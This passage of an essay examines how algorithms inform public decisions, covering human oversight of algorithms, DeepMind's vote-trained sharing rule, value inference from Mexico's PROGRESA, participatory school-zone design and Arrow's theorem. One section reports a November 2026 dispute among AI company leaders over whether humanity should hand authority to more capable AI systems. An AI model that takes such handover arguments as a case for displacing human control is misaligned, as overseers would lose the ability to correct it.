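Asking people for their own choice first is one of the better-supported ideas. Green cites two studies in which people made a preliminary decision before seeing the computer's suggestion, and writes that this can improve how they use the suggestion. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment cannot test this because everyone in it stated a leaning before the chat.

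A council could do this by writing down, before it sees any plans, how much it would pay to keep a home dry. If its eventual vote implied a very different figure, councillors could see the difference and ask what had changed their minds. Neither figure is necessarily better, as with the Longyearbyen residents, whose designs cost far more than they said they would accept.

Green reports that explanations have not helped people use algorithmic predictions well, and have sometimes increased their trust in wrong predictions. Leaving out the recommendation is not enough either, since Green and Chen's participants saw only a forecast.

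The balance of arguments seems to matter. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people with opposite leanings moved closer together when the model gave a larger share of arguments against their leaning and when it stated more facts. The first finding has some experimental support, because the model the researchers had made more one-sided brought people together less.

The case for showing several contrasting plans instead of one recommendation rests more on reasoning than on tests. Showing several would have kept plan B under consideration, and it gives people who disagree about values a choice. Neither the Longyearbyen trial nor San Francisco's use of its spreadsheet compared the two approaches, but a direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could give the same flood problem to several dozen mock councils, showing some of them one recommended plan and others three contrasting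 ones. They could then measure how often the councils in each group chose the plan that most of their members preferred after studying the full list.

### Can a human check make a bad system look safe?

Many laws rely on a human decision to make government algorithms acceptable. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

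He argues that such rules do harm if people cannot do the checking. A government can adopt a flawed tool because a person will supposedly catch its errors, then blame that person when something goes wrong. After facial recognition led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer were disciplined, although the chief and the vendors had chosen the system.

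Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling. The court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, which gives it some influence over who goes to prison. Any useful decision-support system must likewise change some decisions, so influence alone cannot make a human decision a formality. A better test is whether people would still accept the influence once they understood how it worked. The council would probably be glad to have learned that plan D is worse than B, but angry to learn why it never saw B.

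Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, with evidence that people can oversee it, and then to obtain public approval. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has to approve surveillance technology in this way.

One reply is that lawmakers can specify what good oversight requires. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four conditions: the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. It finds the first three reflected in the EU's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act, which *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) reproduces, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The four conditions help diagnose what went wrong for the councillors who chose plan C, who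 had power, self-control and good intentions but did not know that plan B existed. But stating the conditions does not show that anybody can meet them, which was Green's original complaint.

Another objection is that Green places the burden of proof on the new tool and not on existing practice. He himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and fairly than public servants, so a long approval process could also leave people worse off. He would presumably answer that an accurate algorithm does not guarantee better decisions, as the loan experiment found.

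His criticism only partly applies to policy choices. He writes about people who check a computer's output case by case, and a legislature that debates a coastal plan in public is closer to what he recommends than to what he criticizes. But analysis can lend authority to a policy as well as to an arrest, as New York's fire models did in court.

### When the overseer undoes the policy

Overseers can also have too much power. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, distinguish the people who set a system's goals, such as ministers, from those who make the final decision in each case, such as staff in a job centre. If staff can change any recommendation, the minister has no control over whether the system achieves its goals.

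Changing a few individual decisions can shift the outcome of a policy. Suppose a minister has 100 training places for 1,000 unemployed people and wants half of the places to go to people who care for relatives. In ten cases, staff take a place from a carer and give it to someone with better job prospects. Each swap seems sensible, and together they alter only 20 of the 1,000 decisions. But carers now have 40 places instead of 50, and nobody in charge has approved a new target.

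Tschiatschek and his co-authors tested this idea using data on housing in 506 areas around Boston. They trained a model to make yes-or-no predictions while keeping them roughly independent of two sensitive characteristics, one of them the share of Black residents. They then simulated overseers who corrected some of the model's errors. Accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, while the penalty for racial imbalance rose from 6.65 to 7.99, an increase that is not large compared with the margin of error. The original model was also less accurate than a coin toss, and no human overseers took part. The experiment shows that such a conflict can arise, but provides little evidence of how often it does.

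The American judges are better evidence that it happens. Many places introduced risk scores partly to release more defendants before trial, and judges who overruled recommendations for release worked against that aim. A judge may be right that releasing a particular defendant would have been dangerous and that discretion exists for such cases, but overruling the recommendations in thousands of cases amounts to a different policy.

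Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend telling overseers what the goals are and showing them the running totals of everyone's decisions. In the example, staff who could see the number of places for carers falling to 45 would at least know the effect of their decisions. The researchers also suggest that ministers choose the system that performs best under the most damaging changes staff could make. This protects the goals, but it assumes they are worth protecting. If the target for carers were a mistake, the staff who meet the applicants might be the first to notice, so they also need a way to report it to someone who can change it.

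### The dispute of November 2026

If computers come to make better decisions than people, it becomes harder to explain why people should have the last word. Leaders of AI companies argued about this publicly in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Her sources said some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Supporters of this view argue that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters or curing diseases, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over control to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

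Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but also that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decided worse. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

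Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Axios stood by its original article and that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

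Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks that most AI companies reject a handover but have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who opposes a handover, had already said in an October lecture that many people in the industry expect one because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

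Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but much of the work on a public decision falls between the two. Calculating how deep the water will be is a task, and voting for a plan is governing. Writing the objective function and cutting thousands of plans to three could count as either. A company could promise human control, or oppose AI government, and still sell a system that does both and leaves the council to vote on the remaining plans.

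The comparison with cars works because nearly everyone agrees that a better driver is one who causes fewer deaths and injuries. Accident statistics can therefore show that a computer drives better, but statistics could not show in the same way that it chooses better between the harbour quarter and the mill quarter, because the residents disagree about what "better" means. The evidence that people misjudge forecasts is a good reason to leave more of the forecasting to computers, but not to let them decide the town's aims.

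## Can the people affected supply the objective?

If residents disagree about what makes a plan better, perhaps the objective should come from them. Researchers have tried to derive it by training a system to win people's votes, by inferring values from past decisions, and by asking people for goals and weights, as Boston did for school hours and the Bochum researchers did for energy plans. All three approaches require someone to choose how to turn opinions into numbers.

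### A rule trained to win votes

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried the voting approach on a small problem of sharing money. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people play an investment game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players privately chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then determined each player's share.

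The researchers compared three standard rules. The *strict egalitarian* rule splits the fund equally. The *libertarian* rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The *liberal egalitarian* rule pays each player in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so giving 2 coins out of 2 earns twice as much as giving 5 out of 10.

Suppose the three poorer players have 2 coins each and contribute them all. The rich player can contribute 5 coins or none:

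| Rule | Payout to each poorer player if the rich player gives 5 | Rich player's total after giving 5 | Rich player's total after giving nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| Libertarian | 3.2 | 13 | 10 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10 |

Only the libertarian rule makes it worthwhile for the rich player to contribute, and it pays the poorer players least. Real players' behavior was largely consistent with these figures. Contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more but the rich player did not.

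Koster and his co-authors wanted an AI system to find a rule that people would vote for. Testing every attempt on people would have taken too long, so they trained neural networks to imitate how people had contributed in earlier games. These simulated players then voted between two rules, A and B, by a formula:

```
chance of voting for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × d))
```

Here *d* is the player's total payout under A minus the total under B, divided by the number of coins the player receives each round. If A pays 2 coins more than B over the whole game, a player who receives 2 coins a round has an 80% chance of voting for A, while a player who receives 10 coins a round has only a 57% chance. The researchers based this definition on pilot games, in which payouts relative to starting wealth were the best predictor of votes. Winning a poorer player's vote therefore takes fewer extra coins, and the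 poorer players have three of the four votes.

Another network then adjusted a sharing rule to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among the standard rules and mixtures of them. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they gave, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. This discouraged both rich and poor players from living off other people's contributions.

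The final test used 2,508 new players. Each group played under the learned rule and one standard rule, which they knew only as referees A and B, and then voted on which to use for some further paid rounds. The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. Its share depended on how unequal the players were:

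| Coins per round for each poorer player (the rich player gets 10) | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 62% | 44% |
| 4 | 70% | 67% | 52% |
| 6 | 63% | 58% | 58% |
| 8 | 69% | 58% | 51% |
| 10 | 71% | 60% | 65% |

Across the two most unequal games, the learned rule won 47.4% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is statistically compatible with a tie. In the most unequal game alone, it won 43.5%. Simulated voters had given the learned rule between 51% and 52% at every level of inequality, so the simulation did not predict either its poor result among very unequal players or its large win among equal ones.

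Imitating people still helped, since 57.2% of real players preferred the rule trained on human behaviour to a rival trained on simulated players who only tried to maximise their own income. When wealth was unequal, the rival paid the rich player very little, so the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone had less to share. The rule trained on human behaviour also won 63.3% of votes against human referees who earned £2 for each vote, though the referees had at most an hour of training and competed at only one level of inequality.

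### What a majority leaves out

Koster and colleagues write that their method relieves AI researchers of the burden of choosing an objective for each problem. This is only partly true, because the researchers chose the objective of winning the most votes. They also designed the game, gave everyone one vote and picked the rule the network trained against. They gave the network no memory of earlier rounds, partly to keep its own rule simple enough to understand.

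An objective that counts votes ignores how much each person gains or loses. A rule that gave three players one more coin each and cost the fourth player ten coins would win by three votes to one. By far the best predictor of a player's vote was which referee they thought would make them personally better off. In this game the outvoted minority was usually the rich player, which many people would find acceptable. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that elsewhere the same method could let a majority override a disadvantaged minority. They suggest adding protections to the objective, but then somebody would have to decide whom to protect and how strongly.

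The political philosophers Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh, in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling this work democratic. In their view it is "essentially experimental economics coupled with machine learning", and democracy is more than finding the policy a majority prefers. They draw on several theories of democracy. Joseph Schumpeter emphasised elected leaders who compete for votes and then govern. Robert Dahl emphasised the many organisations that speak for different groups. Jürgen Habermas and others emphasised deliberation, in which people may change their minds after hearing good arguments. Chantal Mouffe argued that politics also involves conflict and identity, and that some conflicts should stay unresolved.

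Part of this dispute is about what to call the method. Koster and colleagues say explicitly that they do not want AI to govern, and that elected representatives should decide whether to adopt anything the method finds. But the point about deliberation applies whatever the name. The players could choose A or B, but could not propose a third rule or persuade the rich player that giving more was fair. A vote count at the end of the game records their preferences at that moment, and the system then treats those preferences as fixed. Sætra and colleagues would rather have AI help people understand and deliberate about issues.

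### Reading values from past decisions

Past decisions also imply weights, even if nobody wrote them down. If the invented town once chose the wall and the wetland over the pumps and the wetland, it acted as if protecting a house was worth less than £1,200 a year.

The values behind an aid programme's priorities are harder to infer. A programme may put one family ahead of another because that family would gain more from the money, or because its gains are given more weight. Suppose aid would raise spending by 20% in one group and 10% in another, and the programme gives both groups the same priority. This implies that a given gain counts half as much in the first group as in the second.

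Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, developed a method for separating the two explanations. They assume that a programme ranks households by a score like this one:

```
score = weight × (gain in consumption
                  + a × gain in schooling
                  + b × gain in child health
                  + C)
```

The weight depends on the kind of household, *a* and *b* set how much schooling and health count compared with consumption, and *C* is the value of giving the aid regardless of its effects. If researchers can estimate the gains, they can look for the weights that best reproduce the programme's actual ranking.

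The researchers applied this to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997. It paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month (about $20) if their children went to school or the family went for medical check-ups. The government had chosen 320 of 506 villages at random to join about two years before the rest. The researchers used a machine-learning method to compare the two groups of villages and estimate how much different kinds of household gained. They then examined the poverty score that ranked 6,642 households with children. In 2021 they also asked 315 Mexican residents how such a programme should set its priorities.

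| Effect on a household's weight | Original score | Score used from 2003 | Residents' stated views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous head of household | −11.7% | +1.5% | −5.9% |
| 10% more income | −1.3% | −0.2% | −1.9% |
| One more person in the household | +5.7% | +1.9% | +1.6% |
| Head finished high school | −32.8% | −9.3% | −6.1% |

The result for indigenous households is surprising because the original score ranked them 47% *higher* than similar households. But they gained so much more from the payments that giving them equal weight would have ranked them higher still, at roughly four times the priority of similar households. Average consumption would then have been about 2% higher, although poorer and larger households would have lost some priority.

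The estimates have wide margins of error, and the researchers could not reliably distinguish the original score's weights in the table from the residents' views. A disagreement over children's health is more likely. Residents valued preventing a day of illness in a young child at about 34% of a day's consumption, while the programme's ranking was consistent with a value below 2%.

Mexican officials built the score to identify poor households, before anyone had measured who gained most, so we can't conclude that they decided to value indigenous families 11.7% less. Björkegren and colleagues similarly note that a policymaker with wrong beliefs about a programme's effects can end up with a ranking that contradicts their own values. The results also depend on what the researchers include in the formula. For example, if officials were biased against a racial group but the formula left out race,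 the bias could show up as a preference about income.

This makes the method better for auditing a policy than for writing the next objective. An official who sees the 11.7% penalty can ask whether anyone wants it, but a system that learned its weights from the old ranking would carry the penalty into new decisions.

### Asking for goals and weights

The most direct approach is to ask people. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes doing this over a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries. Staff had been choosing recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients. Sending food to the neediest places could mean longer drives for volunteers, so people had to decide how much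 extra driving was worthwhile.

Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each helped to build a model of their own views. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty, time since their last donation and other factors, and software derived a formula from each person's answers. Participants could also write a formula directly by giving points to each factor. They then looked at the decisions each formula would produce and kept the formula that better represented their views.

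For every new donation, each personal model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings using a voting method called the *Borda rule*. If there are ten possible recipients, the first in each ranking gets 9 points, the second gets 8, and so on down to 0. The system adds up the points and shows the highest-scoring options to a member of staff, along with how each group of stakeholders ranked them on average.

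In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without longer drives. Participants were confident that their models represented them, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in how the staff made decisions. These results are encouraging, but the problem was unusually well suited to this approach. Unlike a town that builds a flood wall once, the charity makes the same kind of decision many times a day, so people can practise on examples, and a poor choice affects one delivery.

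Guan, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries*, tried to collect weights from a much larger public. The school district of Winston-Salem and Forsyth County in North Carolina has more than 50,000 pupils and had not seriously revised its attendance boundaries for about 30 years. It wanted shorter journeys and less separation between richer and poorer pupils. More than 8,400 people answered a survey that asked them to rank six possible priorities for assigning pupils to schools.

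Parents most often ranked schools' academic performance first, and special programmes and activities also ranked highly. The researchers left both out of the model because a district can improve a weak school or move a programme, whereas the model would have treated school performance and programme locations as permanent. That reason is sensible, but it meant the model did not optimise for parents' most common first choice. The survey did not offer safety as an option because earlier research had found that people sometimes use the word to express racial preferences about schools. Parents whose concern was violence could mention it only in a written comment.

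For each school, the weights came from the share of respondents who cared most about a short journey, a social mix or keeping classmates together. The researchers adjusted these shares by race. If half of a school's pupils were Black but only 30% of its respondents were, each Black respondent's answer counted 1.67 times and each other answer 0.71 times. The computer then redrew the boundaries of 67 schools, once with equal weights and once with weights from the survey:

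| | Existing boundaries | Equal weights | Survey weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drive, elementary schools (miles) | 2.20 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Separation of poorer pupils, elementary schools (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Links from elementary schools to middle schools (fewer keeps classmates together) | 59 | 63 | 65 |
| Average drive, middle schools (miles) | 3.35 | 3.07 | 3.08 |
| Separation of poorer pupils, middle schools (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

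Both runs shortened journeys and reduced separation, but the survey weights made almost no difference. Schools whose respondents cared more about a goal did not do significantly better on it. One likely reason is that respondents at schools with many poor pupils tended to want mixing most, but many of those schools are close together in the city centre, so limits on travel left few ways to mix their pupils with others.

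Guan and colleagues argue that this does not make community input pointless, and people did influence the model in other ways. A district staff member asked whether the new maps could avoid splitting up more classmates than the existing boundaries did. The researchers added this as a constraint, and two of the three maps the district published for comment included it. Since both runs in the table had increased the number of links from elementary schools, this question probably changed the maps more than the weights from 8,400 survey responses did.

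### Letting people react to drafts

The survey relied on people being able to state their priorities before seeing a map. San Francisco has tried a different approach to designing school zones. Under a policy that the school board approved in 2020, the zones will replace citywide school choice, and families will choose among several schools in their zone. Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo, in *Optimization Meets Participation*, found that people in the district often could not say precisely what they wanted, such as how evenly the zones should divide poorer pupils. The right figure depends on what the city would have to give up for it, which nobody knows in advance. No possible map met all of the district's ideal conditions.

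They therefore let people search for the limits. A group might start by requiring that no zone have a shortage of school places above 20%, and that no zone's share of poorer pupils differ from the city average by more than 15%. If the computer finds a map that meets both limits, the group tightens one of them and tries again. When no map meets the limits, the group has to decide which one to relax. The process needs no weights, because people choose between actual combinations of limits, much as in the constraint method.

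The search produced 260 combinations. District staff used an interactive display to narrow more than 200 candidate maps to about 25. In the researchers' simulations, dividing the city into six or seven large zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of disadvantaged pupils in them, while eighteen small zones allowed many more children to attend a school within half a mile of home.

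Another tool let people draw their own zones and see at once how the mix of pupils changed. Focus groups added conditions the researchers had not included, for example that zones should not cross parks, hills or major roads. People who know the city can spot such problems on a map even if they would not have thought to list them in a survey.

This fits Edenhofer and Kowarsch's view that people revise their goals when they see the consequences. But the final choice may depend on the starting point. A group that begins with balanced zones and gives up some balance for shorter journeys might choose a different plan from a group that begins with short journeys. Running the search from several starting points would show whether this happens, and would cost less than another round of public meetings.

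### Arrow's theorem

People who react to drafts may still disagree, and somebody then has to combine their preferences. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about the limits of doing this. Suppose there are at least three options and at least two voters, but not infinitely many, and every voter ranks all the options, possibly with ties. Arrow proved that no rule for turning these rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

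- *Unrestricted domain:* the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Collective rationality:* the result is always a complete and consistent ranking, so if the group ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C.
- *Pareto:* if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.
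- *No dictator:* there is no single voter whose strict preferences always become the group's preferences, whatever everyone else wants.

Koster and colleagues used majority votes between two rules at a time, which can fail to produce a consistent group ranking. Suppose three councillors rank the flood plans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Votes about money are especially prone to such cycles because any division of a fixed sum can lose to another that takes a little from one person and shares it among the rest. Koster and colleagues found no cycles in their simulated tournament, probably in part because every rule applied the same formula to all players and so could not single one out.

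The Borda rule in WeBuildAI always produces a consistent ranking, but it does not satisfy independence. Of the nine councillors who voted on the flood plans, four ranked them A-B-C, three C-B-A and two B-C-A. Under the Borda rule, B gets 11 points, and A and C tie with 8 each. Suppose the three who like C best change their minds about B and rank the plans C-A-B. Plan A then rises to 11 points and moves ahead of C, which stays at 8, although nobody has changed their mind about A and C, and five of the nine still prefer C to A. In the same way, which of two food pantries ranks higher could depend on what people think of a third.

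The survey weights in Winston-Salem have a similar weakness because they are based only on first choices. Suppose 40% of people rank short journeys first, 35% rank classmates first, and 25% rank social mix first and classmates second. Short journeys get the largest weight, but if the survey had not asked about social mix, classmates would have led by 60% to 40%. The next step scores each map by miles and pupils. Arrow's theorem does not apply to this step because it does not use people's rankings of the maps.

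Social welfare functions, such as the utilitarian sum, avoid the theorem differently, by using more information than rankings. They include how much each person gains and how that compares with other people's gains. Somebody has to make those comparisons, which was the difficulty with distributional weights. Inferring values from past policy does not combine residents' preferences, so it may not satisfy the Pareto condition and could recover weights that every resident would reject.

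The remaining possibility is to give up unrestricted domain, which is reasonable if people's preferences follow a pattern. The nine councillors can be ordered by how much they want to spend, and none ranks the middle plan, B, last. When everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal on a single scale like this, majority voting gives a consistent ranking, in this case B, then C, then A. Discussion might help a group reach such a pattern if it leads people to agree on which issue divides them. A single scale seems unlikely for school zones, where people care about distance, poverty, race and school places at once.

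### Who takes part, and who sets the question

Even a perfect rule for combining preferences would leave out anyone who was not asked. Lee and colleagues recruited their initial 23 participants through the charity's email list, and all but one were white. None took part as a client who depends on the donated food. The researchers explain that clients generally do not know where the food comes from, and that the charity did not have their contact details for privacy reasons, so staff at the recipient organisations represented them. These staff know their clients well, but a food pantry might want large, regular deliveries while a client might care more about what is in them.

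Most of the focus groups in San Francisco were made up of officials from the schools, the transport agency and the city's department for children and families, although one was for parent leaders. The Winston-Salem project reached far more people, but more than half of its respondents were white, compared with about a third of the district's pupils. As with San Francisco's survey on school hours, adjusting the answers by race cannot show what the people who did not respond think. The researchers would have preferred to adjust by income, which was closer to the project's purpose, but they had no income data.

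People who do take part usually answer a question that someone else wrote. The DeepMind players chose between two rules, and the North Carolina parents ranked a list of six factors. Liu and Xiao, in *Yea or Nay*, cite a review of 21 projects that tried to involve people in developing AI. The review found that most projects only informed or consulted people. Liu and Xiao add that such projects rarely let people decide whether to use AI at all.

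One example is from September 2024, when California's governor announced that the state would explore using generative AI to address homelessness. Many people online replied that the state should build affordable housing and control rents instead. A survey about how the AI should weigh different groups of homeless people could not have recorded that answer.
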